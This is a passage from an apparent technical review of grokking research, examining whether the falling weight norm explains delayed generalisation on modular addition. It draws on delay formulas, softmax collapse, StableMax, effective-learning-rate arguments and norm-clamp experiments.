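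They suggest that the norm at memorisation may depend on the learning rate, which would change the log ratio. But the norm ratio was about 13 at η = 0.001, and it would have to be over a million at η = 0.0001 for the norms alone to account for the rise in T_grok × η. Something else must have slowed those runs. Noise from the small batches is one candidate, since the May runs used every training pair at each step, but neither paper tested this.

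The March paper also varied η and λ together, in a grid of nine combinations with five runs each. If the delay is inversely proportional to ηλ, T_grok × ηλ should be roughly constant. It averaged 9.58, with a standard deviation about 2.7 times the average. Truong and colleagues take this as approximate support and say the average matches the learning-rate sweep. It matches only the slowest runs in that sweep, which used a learning rate not in the grid. At the three learning rates in the grid, the sweep gave values from 1.68 to 2.64. A few very slow runs probably raised the average, since a run at η = 0.001 and λ = 2 that takes 43,667 steps contributes a value of 87.

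The May data are much better evidence for inverse scaling. Across those runs the delay was proportional to η^−1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.08 in the exponent.

### Changing the norm ratio

Testing the norm ratio requires holding η and λ fixed, so that only the ratio changes in the formula. The March experiments held both fixed and varied p, with seven runs for each of seven primes. As p rose, V_mem fell and V_post rose, so the ratio shrank from 28.5 to 7.5, and the delay shortened too.

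Over the 49 runs, the correlation between the measured delay and the formula's prediction was 0.91, which is the main evidence for the logarithm in the delay law. But the number of possible frequencies and the number of training pairs also grow with p, so many other quantities would correlate with the delay just as strongly.

The sizes of the changes don't match well either. Between p = 53 and p = 127, the measured delay falls 3.6-fold, while the predicted delay falls only 1.7-fold.

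Schiffman explains the effect of p without using the norm ratio. In this theory each of the (p − 1)/2 available frequencies helps to raise the margin on unseen pairs, measured here without rescaling the weights. After memorisation the margin m follows

dm/dt = −λm + cλp,

where the constant c absorbs the fixed numerical factors. The first term is the shrinkage from weight decay. The second is the push from the remaining gradient, which Schiffman assumes, without deriving it, to be proportional to λ. The margin starts near zero and rises towards cp. The network generalises when m passes a threshold, which gives

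delay = −Ω × log(1 − p_crit/p).

Here Ω is a time constant proportional to 1/(ηλ), and p_crit is the smallest p at which the margin can reach the threshold. Schiffman fitted the two constants to one-layer transformers with p between 31 and 101, and found Ω = 2,767 and p_crit = 23.1, with an R² of 0.998. Two-layer transformers gave a p_crit of about 21, and those trained at p = 11, 13 and 17 did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

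Schiffman's one-layer networks had the same width, learning rate, weight decay and share of training data as the March networks, so the curve is directly comparable with the March delays.

| p | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay, March | Norm formula | Schiffman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 2,086 | 1,679 | 1,580 |
| 67 | 5,456 | 220 | 1,715 | 1,610 | 1,170 |
| 89 | 4,653 | 277 | 1,328 | 1,416 | 830 |
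| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 950 | 1,322 | 750 |
| 101 | 4,112 | 291 | 942 | 1,326 | 720 |
| 113 | 3,645 | 390 | 671 | 1,119 | 630 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 585 | 1,004 | 560 |

The norm formula misses the measured delays by 36% on average, even though it uses norms from the same runs. Schiffman's curve misses them by 21%, although Schiffman fitted it to other networks and the last two primes lie outside its range. This shows that the correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence for the norm ratio, but it doesn't establish Schiffman's mechanism.

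Schiffman also checked whether larger primes shorten the delay only because they provide more training pairs. Two controls increased the number of training examples without changing p. One trained a single network on two to four separate copies of the table for p = 31, each with its own symbols, and the other gave every number two or three interchangeable names. The delays stayed within about a third of the value for p = 31, whereas a rule based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.

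Differences between seeds provide another test, because p is fixed there as well. In one of the ten March runs at p = 97, training accuracy passed 99% at step 1,200 instead of step 800, and by then V had fallen to 2,256. The formula predicts the shortest delay for this run, 988 steps, compared with about 1,280 for the others. Truong and colleagues cite this run as confirmation, but its measured delay was 1,000 steps, exactly the average of the other nine. Across all ten runs, the correlation between predicted and measured delays is about 0.02. Accuracy was recorded only every 200 steps, so the test would miss small effects, but it does not support the formula.

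The May paper gives a similar result for a wider set of runs. In a pooled regression, the log norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation in the delay (R² = 0.08). Truong and colleagues prefer to fit the decay of the norm within each run, where the median R² is 0.97. Those fits show that the norm falls roughly exponentially, but they don't test whether the size of the fall determines the delay.

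### Which norm to measure

Part of the problem may be that V_mem and V_post are poor measures of where the transition starts and ends. V_mem depends on exactly when training accuracy passes 99%, because the norm is already changing quickly by then. At the same p, η and λ, the average V_mem was 2,648 in one March experiment, 3,716 in another and 4,297 in a third.

V_post describes the network long after it has generalised. In the May runs at p = 97, V was about 12,000 at memorisation, 2,300 when test accuracy reached 50%, and roughly 500 at the end. V was still almost five times its final value when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly, so a formula that uses V_post includes a fall in the norm that happens after the delay.

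V_post is not a fixed property of the Fourier solution either, since it rose from 266 to 1,942 in the March runs as λ fell from 1 to 0.1. AdamW may explain part of this. Its gradient steps have a roughly fixed size, so they add to the squared norm at a steady rate, while weight decay removes a fixed fraction of it. The two effects balance at a squared norm proportional to η/λ. The March values roughly fit this pattern, since V_post × λ stays between 266 and 291 for λ from 0.3 to 1, but it drops to 194 at λ = 0.1.

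The May paper therefore replaces V_post with V_*, the squared norm at which test accuracy reaches 50%. This cut the prediction error for new learning rates and weight decays from 32.8% to 17.7%. But V_* isn't constant either. It rose from about 1,200 at p = 53 to 3,400 at p = 113, so a value measured at one p can't be used at another.

### Predicting the delay of a new run

A formula for the delay would be useful if it predicted how long to keep training. The March paper proposes measuring V_mem when the network memorises, fitting the decay curve to the next 50 to 100 steps, and putting the results into the formula. The floor is hard to estimate this early because, at the fitted rate, V covers only about 13% of its distance to the floor in 100 steps.

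Truong and colleagues tested the predictor on 60 seeds at one setting. The average error was 34.6%, and the prediction was too long in 57 of the 60 runs. The delay varied by only about 19% from seed to seed. The average delay of a few earlier runs at this setting would predict the next one with an error of around 15%, so the formula could only be useful at settings that nobody has tried yet.

The May paper tested this using two constants from ten runs at η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97: a contraction rate of about 0.5ηλ and V_* = 2,501. For each new run, it used only these constants, the run's η and λ, and the measured V_mem.

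| New runs | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Other learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus MLPs | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus other primes | 46 | 23.3% |

The delays in the first group differ by a factor of up to 41, and an average error of 17.7% is about as small as the variation between seeds allows. This is the strongest result for the delay law. (The ten calibration runs included four MLPs and three transformers trained on multiplication, so the MLP runs are not a completely new architecture.)

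The measured norms improve the prediction only a little, and nearly all of the 41-fold range comes from η and λ. Across 15 transformer settings, V_* was always between 16% and 25% of V_mem, so the logarithm in the formula hardly changed. At the calibration setting, the formula gives a delay of about 3.1/(ηλ) steps. Using that expression for every setting in the first group, without measuring any norm, would miss the median grokking times by about 21% on average.

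The formula did worst where the delay changed for a different reason. At p = 53 the networks took a median of 8,100 steps to generalise, and the average prediction error was 69.5%. Truong and colleagues attribute the large errors at small primes to variation in V_*. Using the V_* measured at p = 53 reduces the error, but the formula then predicts about 3,650 steps, still less than half the observed time.

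Results for two-layer transformers also depended on how grokking time was defined. All 29 runs at the same setting reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty passed 99% soon afterwards, but the other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps. In those nine, the weight norm fell too far and then grew back, while accuracy stayed a few points short of 99%. When the threshold was set at 95% and the constants were recalibrated on the other 20 runs, the formula's predictions for these nine were off by 15.5% on average.

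### Training on less of the table

The amount of training data enters the formula only through the norms. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer at p = 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the same values as in the March experiments, but they used 20% of the table instead of half and a network four times as wide. All five runs generalised, with delays of 30,000 to 76,000 steps and an average of 50,800, compared with an average of 1,000 in the March experiments.

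A falling norm can't plausibly explain a delay that long. Even at the slower of the two fitted rates, 0.48ηλ, the squared norm would have to shrink by a factor of about 40 billion. If the norm fell at close to the usual rate, it must have settled early in the delay, and the network then trained for tens of thousands more steps before it generalised. The comparison can't separate the effect of less data from the effect of the wider network. But the transformers in the spectral-entropy experiments, which had the usual width and also trained on 20% of the table, took more than 14,000 steps.

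The delay can vary widely between runs that differ only in seed. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer MLPs using SGD with momentum. Three had delays between 20,000 and 32,000 steps, one had a delay of 210,000, and one did not generalise within 400,000. For the formula to explain the difference between 20,000 and 210,000 steps at the same contraction rate, the logarithm of the norm ratio would have to be about ten times as large in the slower run.

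### Whether the timings favour the norm account

The delay is close to inversely proportional to weight decay from about λ = 0.1 to λ = 1, and up to λ = 3 in Schiffman's networks. It also scales inversely with the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.002 in the May runs, but in the March runs this relationship breaks down below 0.001. The norm account predicts both relationships, but so do the theories of Kim, Schiffman, and Pracher and colleagues. The logarithm of the norm ratio is specific to the norm account, and it is the part of the formula that the measurements support least.

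One set of measurements in the May paper suggests that the norm is not the limiting factor in the delay. Truong and colleagues tracked the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, and compared how quickly the angle and the norm settled. In six runs, the norm had a time constant of about 1,200 steps and the angle one of about 4,800. Over 36 runs in 12 settings, the norm settled between three and four times as fast as the angle on average. They call the delay "direction-limited", although elsewhere in the paper they describe the norm's contraction as the slower process.

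By the time test accuracy reached 50%, the weights had turned by 44 to 55 degrees in most settings and 73 degrees at p = 53. Predicting the delay from the angle requires knowing how fast the weights turn while the Fourier solution forms, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

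## Must the weight norm fall for the network to generalise?

The strongest version of the norm account implies that a network that has memorised its training pairs can't generalise until its weight norm falls. A single run that generalises late while its norm rises would refute this. Each counterexample needs a measured norm curve, because the norm could fall even without weight decay.

Runs with weight decay mostly fit the claim that the weight norm must fall. Manir and Rupa measured the size of a typical weight in five networks of the same width. It started between 0.1 and 0.4 and had fallen to an average of 0.022 by the time the networks generalised, with a variation of about 15% between networks.

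*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar pattern for addition modulo 31, in networks trained with Adam for 15,000 epochs. Every run with weight decay between 0 and 0.003 generalised, and no run without decay did. The paper tracks the norm of only the part of the weights that doesn't affect the training answers. By the end of training, this norm was smaller in every configuration that generalised than in every one that only memorised. At epoch 300, however, some runs that later generalised had a larger norm than some that never did.

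These results don't show that the fall is necessary, because weight decay shrinks the weights whether or not generalisation depends on it.

### Networks that generalise while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues published the first clear counterexample in 2023. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) deliberately made the norm grow while a network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Three papers from 2025 describe networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norms rose: *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues), *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau) and *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi).

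| | Task | Network | Optimiser and decay | Loss | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | addition mod 23 | two-layer MLP | plain gradient descent, no decay | squared error | rises during training |
| Golechha | 1,000 images of digits | three-layer MLP | AdamW, λ = 0.01 | squared error, plus a reward for a larger norm | keeps rising |
| Prieto and colleagues | addition mod 113 | MLP with two hidden layers | AdamW, no decay | cross-entropy with a modified softmax | rises substantially |
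| Notsawo and colleagues | addition mod 97 | MLP | gradient training, no decay | training loss plus an ℓ1 penalty | uneven, with a rise after memorisation |
| Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi | addition and subtraction mod 107 | one-layer transformer | Adam, no decay | modified softmax, plus imitation of a trained network | rises |

The run by Kumar and colleagues is the simplest of these, since nothing in it penalises or rewards the size of the weights. They also checked that the test loss fell late, because accuracy can mislead when a network trains on squared error. They found late generalisation with a rising norm in a toy problem unrelated to modular arithmetic, too.

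Golechha's run is harder to interpret because its reward for a larger norm probably outweighed weight decay. The reward was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm, but Adam divides each gradient by the size of recent gradients plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the training gradients have almost vanished, this constant dominates the divisor, so the reward can grow each weight by up to 0.004% per step, while decay shrinks it by only 0.001%.

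Golechha concludes that the norm is not the cause of grokking. The run on the digit task supports only the narrower conclusion that the norm need not fall. It used a single setting that Golechha found by manual search, and in a second experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell in the usual way. (Golechha describes the loss as cross-entropy in the text but lists it as squared error in the settings.) Chou and colleagues trace the delay on the digit task to unusual starting conditions that first damage the network's features, and don't regard it as genuine grokking.

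Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi used distillation, which trains one network to match another's output probabilities. The "teacher" had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the "student" learned the same operation modulo 107. Trained on 30% of the table, the student generalised with or without weight decay, and its weight norm rose. With no teacher, the network trained using Adam failed to generalise in 15,000 steps without weight decay, but generalised with it. The teacher may supply the structure that weight decay would otherwise help the network to find, so this result is weak evidence about networks that have to find it alone.

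### Penalties on other properties of the weights

Notsawo and colleagues replaced weight decay with either an ℓ1 or a nuclear norm penalty. The ℓ1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes many weights to zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Penalising it favours low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values. An MLP trained on 40% of the table for p = 97 grokked under either penalty, as it did under an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the squared norm. Weaker penalties and lower learning rates lengthened the delay in each case.

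They also proved a general result about the timing. With learning rate η and a weak penalty of strength β, gradient descent first fits the training data close to its starting point. It then takes on the order of

D² / (ηβε)

further steps to bring the penalised quantity within about ε of its minimum. Here D is the distance from the weights at the time of fitting to the nearest minimum of the loss plus penalty. The theorem allows for many kinds of penalty, so the 1/(ηλ) delay seen with weight decay isn't specific to the weight norm. It doesn't guarantee generalisation, which depends on whether the penalty favours a solution that also works on new data.

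The choice of penalty decided whether training succeeded in a simpler problem, which was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. An ℓ1 penalty recovered the list after a delay. Weight decay led to the list with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that matched the sums, which was the wrong list. When training with weight decay started from large values, the error in the recovered list dropped abruptly as the norm fell, but never came close to zero. A falling ℓ2 norm was therefore not sufficient in this problem, although *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) had treated it as sufficient for grokking, partly because the fall usually begins before test accuracy rises.

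Depth could replace the penalty in the same problem. Notsawo and colleagues wrote each entry as a product of several trainable factors and started the factors small. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the product of the others, so larger entries grow faster and the rest stay near zero. This result is for linear networks, so it doesn't show that adding layers would make a network grok modular addition.

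### How rounding errors stop learning

The results so far don't explain why weight decay so often seems necessary. Prieto and colleagues attribute the apparent need to rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

A network that fits its training pairs can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores, without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, the scores grow with the Lth power of the weight norm, so scaling up the weights without changing their direction is enough. After memorisation, the weight updates in their MLPs and transformers turned towards the weights' own direction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 is exact alignment.

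As the scores grow, the computer eventually loses track of the wrong answers. If the right answer leads wrong answer j by m_j, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−m_j)).

Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. With 113 possible answers, this happens in the softmax once the right answer's score is about 22 higher than every other score. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the right answer's score are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

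The scores of the wrong answers still receive tiny gradients, but these are not enough to keep the network improving. Prieto and colleagues took a network that was on its way to generalising and removed the gradients for the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onwards. The network stopped improving, much as networks do after a natural collapse.

*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this kind of collapse, called absorption, from underflow, in which e^(−m) itself becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the lead reaches roughly 90 to 100. The gradients for the wrong answers then vanish as well.

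To test whether collapse prevents grokking, Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without regularisation and counted the training pairs affected at each epoch. When they trained on 40% of the table, collapse set in before test accuracy improved at all. With larger shares, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postponed collapse and let test accuracy rise further. But the extra precision soon stops helping, because it raises the lead needed for collapse only from about 22 to 42. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, the weights need to grow by only about a quarter to increase the lead that much.

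Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so the collapse comes sooner. This may be why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when they trained on half of a table, while Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30%, did not.

### Generalising without weight decay

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Their version, StableMax, turns a score x into x + 1 if x is positive or zero and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative, then divides by the total as usual. For scores of 20 and −20, the ordinary softmax makes the first answer about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the second. StableMax makes it 441 times as likely, which a computer can represent easily.

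With this one change, the MLP grokked without weight decay when trained on 40% of the table, while its norm rose substantially. Its output weights were concentrated in a few Fourier frequencies, so it seems to have found the usual kind of solution. Adding a penalty on the size of the scores also produced grokking. Dividing the scores by 100,000 before the softmax only delayed the collapse. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain answers, prevented the collapse but also kept the network from generalising fully.

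StableMax doesn't remove the delay, so rounding errors can explain why some networks never generalise but not why others generalise late. For the delay, Prieto and colleagues blame the growth of the scores itself. They tested this with an optimiser called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − ((θ · ∇L)/(θ · θ)) θ.

The remaining part can turn the weight vector but can't simply lengthen it. A transformer trained with this version of SGD on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On addition, an MLP trained with the AdamW version generalised sooner than one trained with the best weight decay tried.

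With plain SGD, ⊥Grad also guarantees that the norm never falls, because each step is at right angles to the weights and so, by Pythagoras, adds its squared length to the squared norm. Generalisation therefore doesn't require a falling norm. But the result fits a weaker version of the norm account, in which norm growth during memorisation causes the delay. ⊥Grad prevents most of that growth, and networks in *Omnigrok* that started with small weights also generalised quickly.

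### What weight decay contributes

Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which naïve loss minimisation grows them. Early on, growing the weights lowers the training loss by more than it raises the ℓ2 penalty, so the network still memorises first. Later the two effects balance, and the remaining updates change the weights' direction. On this view, weight decay prevents the collapse and stops the growth of the scores from dominating training, but it doesn't have to bring the norm down to any particular value.

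The choice of loss matters for the same reason. Under squared error, a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. This may be why shallow networks trained with squared error, such as those of Kumar and colleagues, grok without weight decay.

Softmax Collapse can't be the only obstacle, however, because Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise without regularisation even on squared error, which involves no softmax. They also found a second rounding problem when using plain gradient descent on cross-entropy, where the updates became so small that adding them to the stored weights left many of the weights unchanged. Adam mostly avoids this by enlarging small gradients, but learning can still stop early if its stabilising constant is too large.

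The kind of penalty also matters. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in transformers under an ℓ1 penalty, although Notsawo and colleagues did find it in an MLP. Prieto and colleagues note that scaling up the weights adds most to the largest ones, whereas an ℓ1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. The penalty may therefore be too weak to contain a transformer's large weights.

### Slingshots

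Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) had earlier linked grokking without weight decay to unstable training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, they observed that networks trained for a long time with Adam go through sudden spikes in training loss while the weight norm grows rapidly. Generalisation can follow these spikes, which they call slingshots. In their experiments on division, stronger weight decay removed both the slingshots and the delay, and the network soon reached high accuracy on unseen examples.

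Prieto and colleagues hypothesise that slingshots may help a network escape Softmax Collapse. When many gradients become zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks, so the next nonzero gradient can cause a very large step, which could move the network out of the collapse. Nanda and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic can make slingshots disappear, which supports this hypothesis. Slingshots can't explain grokking in general, since Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with plain gradient descent, which keeps no such average.

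### The size of updates relative to the weights

A large norm could also slow learning in a way unrelated to rounding. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that what matters is the *effective learning rate*, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If multiplying the weights by a constant leaves a network's output unchanged, only their direction matters, and a step of a given length changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The effective learning rate is then η/‖θ‖ for Adam and η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, whose steps also shrink because the gradients get smaller as the weights grow.

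In the March run on addition modulo 97, the norm fell from about 62 at memorisation to about 17. At the lower norm, an Adam step of the same length turns the weight vector 3.6 times as far. Weight decay could help the network learn features faster by making each update larger relative to the weights, and a higher learning rate should do the same even if the norm did not fall.

Lyle and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 117, training a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the table for a million steps. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay. They let some networks train freely and rescaled the weights of others from time to time to keep the norm roughly constant. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds. The freely trained networks did so only with strong weight decay, and changing their learning rate had more effect than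 changing the decay.

They could also choose when a network generalised. In one experiment, they trained for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised it. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalisation, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

Large relative updates are not always enough. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to the transformer, the networks with rescaled weights failed completely. They explain that normalisation enlarged the inputs to the attention layer, so each position attended too narrowly and training became harder. Rescaling prevented the networks from correcting this by shrinking the relevant weights. Applying weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers restored generalisation, so one part of the network had to shrink even with the total norm held constant.

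A network also doesn't always need a rising effective learning rate. In the StableMax runs, the weight norm grew while the learning rate stayed fixed, so the relative updates probably became smaller by this measure, yet the network still generalised. The effective learning rate may only need to stay high enough for the features to keep changing.

### The norm account's reply

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues accept that the weight norm is not a universal cause of grokking. They argue that it controls the timing only in networks where it sets the scale of the output. They expect this control to weaken with layer normalisation, with penalties on a property other than the ℓ2 norm, and with tasks whose solution isn't tied to one norm.

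This accounts well for the results of Notsawo and colleagues, whose penalties act on something other than the ℓ2 norm, but less well for the other cases. Truong and colleagues describe Golechha's networks as trained without weight decay, but the listed weight decay is 0.01. They also suggest that normalisation explains results like those of Lyle and colleagues, but the networks that generalised quickly at a constant norm had no layer normalisation, while the ones that failed had it. The MLPs of Kumar and Prieto had no normalisation layers either, so their weight norms did affect the scale of the output. The norm account can exclude them only if it is limited to training with ℓ2 decay.

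The weight norm does not have to fall for delayed generalisation to occur on modular addition. The strongest counterexamples are the rising-norm runs of Kumar and colleagues and the StableMax runs, because neither used a teacher or rewarded norm growth. Truong and Truong's minimum delay doesn't rule out such runs, since it applies only to training with regularisation.

Still, a network trained with cross-entropy on a small share of the table, at ordinary precision, usually needs something to limit the growth of its scores, and weight decay does this reliably. With weight decay, the norm usually falls before or during generalisation. Large weights may also lengthen the delay by inflating the scores or by making each update relatively smaller. None of these experiments compared a range of fixed norms at the same learning rate, so they don't show how strongly the norm itself affects the timing.

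## What happens when the weight norm is held fixed

Ordinary runs can't show how much the norm affects the timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 networks with a clear grokking gap, and all 14 had a smaller norm when they generalised than when they memorised. The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking time, but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. The faster fall might cause the earlier generalisation, or stronger weight decay might cause both.

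An experimenter can separate these possibilities by setting the norm directly. Two runs start from the same weights and train on the same pairs, differing only in the norm imposed on them. If they generalise at different times, the cause must be the norm or something that changes with it. The second explanation matters because larger weights usually produce larger output scores.

### Freezing the norm at memorisation

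In *First-Passage Prediction*, Truong and colleagues intervened in 12 runs of a one-layer transformer as soon as training accuracy reached 99%. The task was addition modulo 97, and each run lasted up to 30,000 steps.

| Change at memorisation | Runs that generalised | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | falls |
| All weights multiplied by 0.9, once | 3 of 3 | falls |
| Weights rescaled after every step to keep the norm constant | 0 of 3 | constant |
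| Weight decay switched off | 0 of 3 | grows |

Truong and colleagues conclude from the six failures that the norm has to fall. In those runs, the weights also ended only 10 to 13 degrees from their direction at memorisation, whereas the other networks' weights had turned about 47 degrees by the time test accuracy reached 50%.

The norm was frozen at about 109, while the networks that generalised did so after their norm had fallen to about 48. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen at a lower fixed norm. The six runs with a frozen norm failed to generalise within 30,000 steps, but they might have done so with more training.

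### The norm at generalisation in free training

A month later, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tested a range of fixed norms. Truong and colleagues mostly used an MLP that turns each number into a list of 128 values, joins the two lists and passes them through 256 hidden units. The norm covers the model's three weight matrices but not its biases. They trained the model with AdamW, usually on 40% of the table, using every training pair at each step.

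The networks first trained without a fixed weight norm, to measure w_c, the norm at which test accuracy reached 90%. For p = 59 and λ = 1, w_c stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the table used for training varied from 30% to 65%. The learning rate also hardly affected w_c. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold, but w_c stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

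The apparent threshold, w_c, depends on the weight decay and the size of the table. It was about 49 at λ = 3, 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3, and it rose from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. The Fourier structure in the embedding table became clearer while the norm fell towards w_c, so these runs alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Clamping the norm

To separate them, Truong and colleagues let each network memorise and then applied a norm clamp. After every training step, the clamp multiplies the weights W by a single number:

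W → W × ρw_c/‖W‖.

The norm then stays at ρ times w_c. The networks being compared had the same starting weights and training pairs, and they followed the same path until the clamp began. Because the clamp scales all the matrices together, the networks could still change the direction of their weights and shift norm from one layer to another.

The clamp also cancels weight decay almost completely. Decay shrinks all three matrices by the same fraction, and the clamp immediately scales them back. These networks still generalised, which suggests that the norm doesn't have to keep falling and that something other than shrinkage can drive the change of solution.

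The networks generalised at every norm tested. The table gives the median grokking time in steps for p = 59, with 16 seeds for each combination of norm and learning rate.

| Held norm | ρ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
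| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

At the usual learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm by about half made the networks take 19 times as long. (The true factor is slightly larger, because a few runs at the highest norm had not generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps.)

We can also use the table to test Lyle and colleagues' explanation that a large norm slows learning by making each update relatively smaller. At a norm of 71.0, a step of the same length turns the weights about two-thirds as far as at 46.4. An eightfold higher learning rate more than makes up for this. Yet the networks held at 71.0 took 16,893 steps at the highest rate, 11 times as long as those held at 46.4 took at the lowest. The relative size of the updates therefore can't account for most of the norm's effect in these networks.

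### What the exponent means

For values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.15, the grokking time fits

T_grok ∝ e^(αρ),

with α about 7.5. Raising the held norm by 10% of w_c therefore multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. A network that takes 4,077 steps at ρ = 1 should take about 8,600 at ρ = 1.1 and 12,500 at ρ = 1.15. The measured time at ρ = 1.15 was 13,426.

The logarithmic formula for free training implies a much weaker dependence on the norm. If weight decay acts alone at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a norm that is 10% higher at memorisation adds about 100 steps, the time decay needs to remove the extra 10%. The logarithmic formula gives the time the norm takes to fall, while the exponential one describes how slowly the network learns if the norm can't fall.

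Truong and colleagues repeated the clamps for five primes. At the smallest, p = 31, the model did not generalise in time with ρ = 0.85, perhaps because its weights were then too small to form the solution efficiently. The other four primes gave exponents of 7.92 at p = 41, 7.56 at p = 53, 7.42 at p = 59 and 7.07 at p = 71. They attribute this steady decline to differences between seeds, and a shared exponent of 7.49 fits all four primes well (R² = 0.996).

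Later measurements suggest that the exponent does fall as p grows. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, fitted the same kind of curve for primes up to 113, but against the norm itself instead of ρ. Converted to ρ, those fits give exponents of almost 9 at p = 43, 7.6 at p = 59 and about 6 at p = 97 and p = 113. So 7.5 is a good average for the four primes in the first study, but probably not a constant for all modular addition.

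### Does the delay level off at high norms?

Somewhere above ρ ≈ 1.15, the delay starts to grow more slowly than the exponential predicts. In a finer sweep at p = 59, the exponential fitted well up to ρ = 1.25, but at 1.30 the networks took only about 70% of the predicted time. At p = 41 and ρ = 1.30, they took 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000. All of those runs finished well within the limit of 160,000 steps, so missing slow runs didn't cause the shortfall.

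Rounding errors may be part of the cause. Truong repeated two of the p = 59 clamps in 64-bit arithmetic, which postpones softmax collapse. At ρ = 1.15, precision made little difference to the median time to generalise, which was 12,750 steps in 32-bit and 12,160 in 64-bit. At ρ = 1.25, the 32-bit networks generalised after about 25,400 steps, and collapse affected 31% of their training pairs. The 64-bit networks had not generalised after 60,000 steps.

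This is surprising, since softmax collapse usually stops a network from generalising. Truong regards the early generalisation in 32-bit arithmetic as spurious. One possible cause is slingshots, which are sudden instabilities that are sometimes followed by generalisation. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that removing the softmax's rounding bugs eliminates slingshots.

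Whatever the cause, the 64-bit result casts doubt on the levelling-off. The exponential formula predicts that the time will roughly double between ρ = 1.15 and ρ = 1.25, but in 64-bit arithmetic it grew at least fivefold. Without rounding errors, the delay might rise faster than the exponential at high norms. Above some norm, these networks might even never generalise, a possibility Truong and colleagues leave open.

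### Why the frozen networks may only have been slow

The clamp results offer another explanation for the failures in *First-Passage Prediction*. The frozen runs may have been too slow to generalise within the 30,000-step limit. Their norm was about 2.3 times the norm at which the controls generalised. In the later MLPs, holding the norm at 1.3 times its usual value made the median run about seven times as long. The controls in *First-Passage Prediction* needed 2,000 to 4,000 steps, so a 15-fold slowdown would have put the frozen runs beyond the limit.

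Truong and colleagues made this mistake themselves in an earlier version of the clamp study, when they stopped training after 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevented generalisation. At η = 0.001, none of the MLPs held at ρ = 1.30 had generalised by then, but most had by step 30,000. A transformer clamped at ρ = 1.15 also seemed stuck after 30,000 steps, then generalised at around 74,000.

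So the freezing experiment doesn't show that a falling norm is required. We also can't tell whether the frozen networks would eventually have generalised, because nobody has tested clamps anywhere near 2.3 times w_c. The runs without weight decay are even harder to interpret, because their norm kept growing and nothing limited the size of their scores.

### One-off rescaling and stronger weight decay

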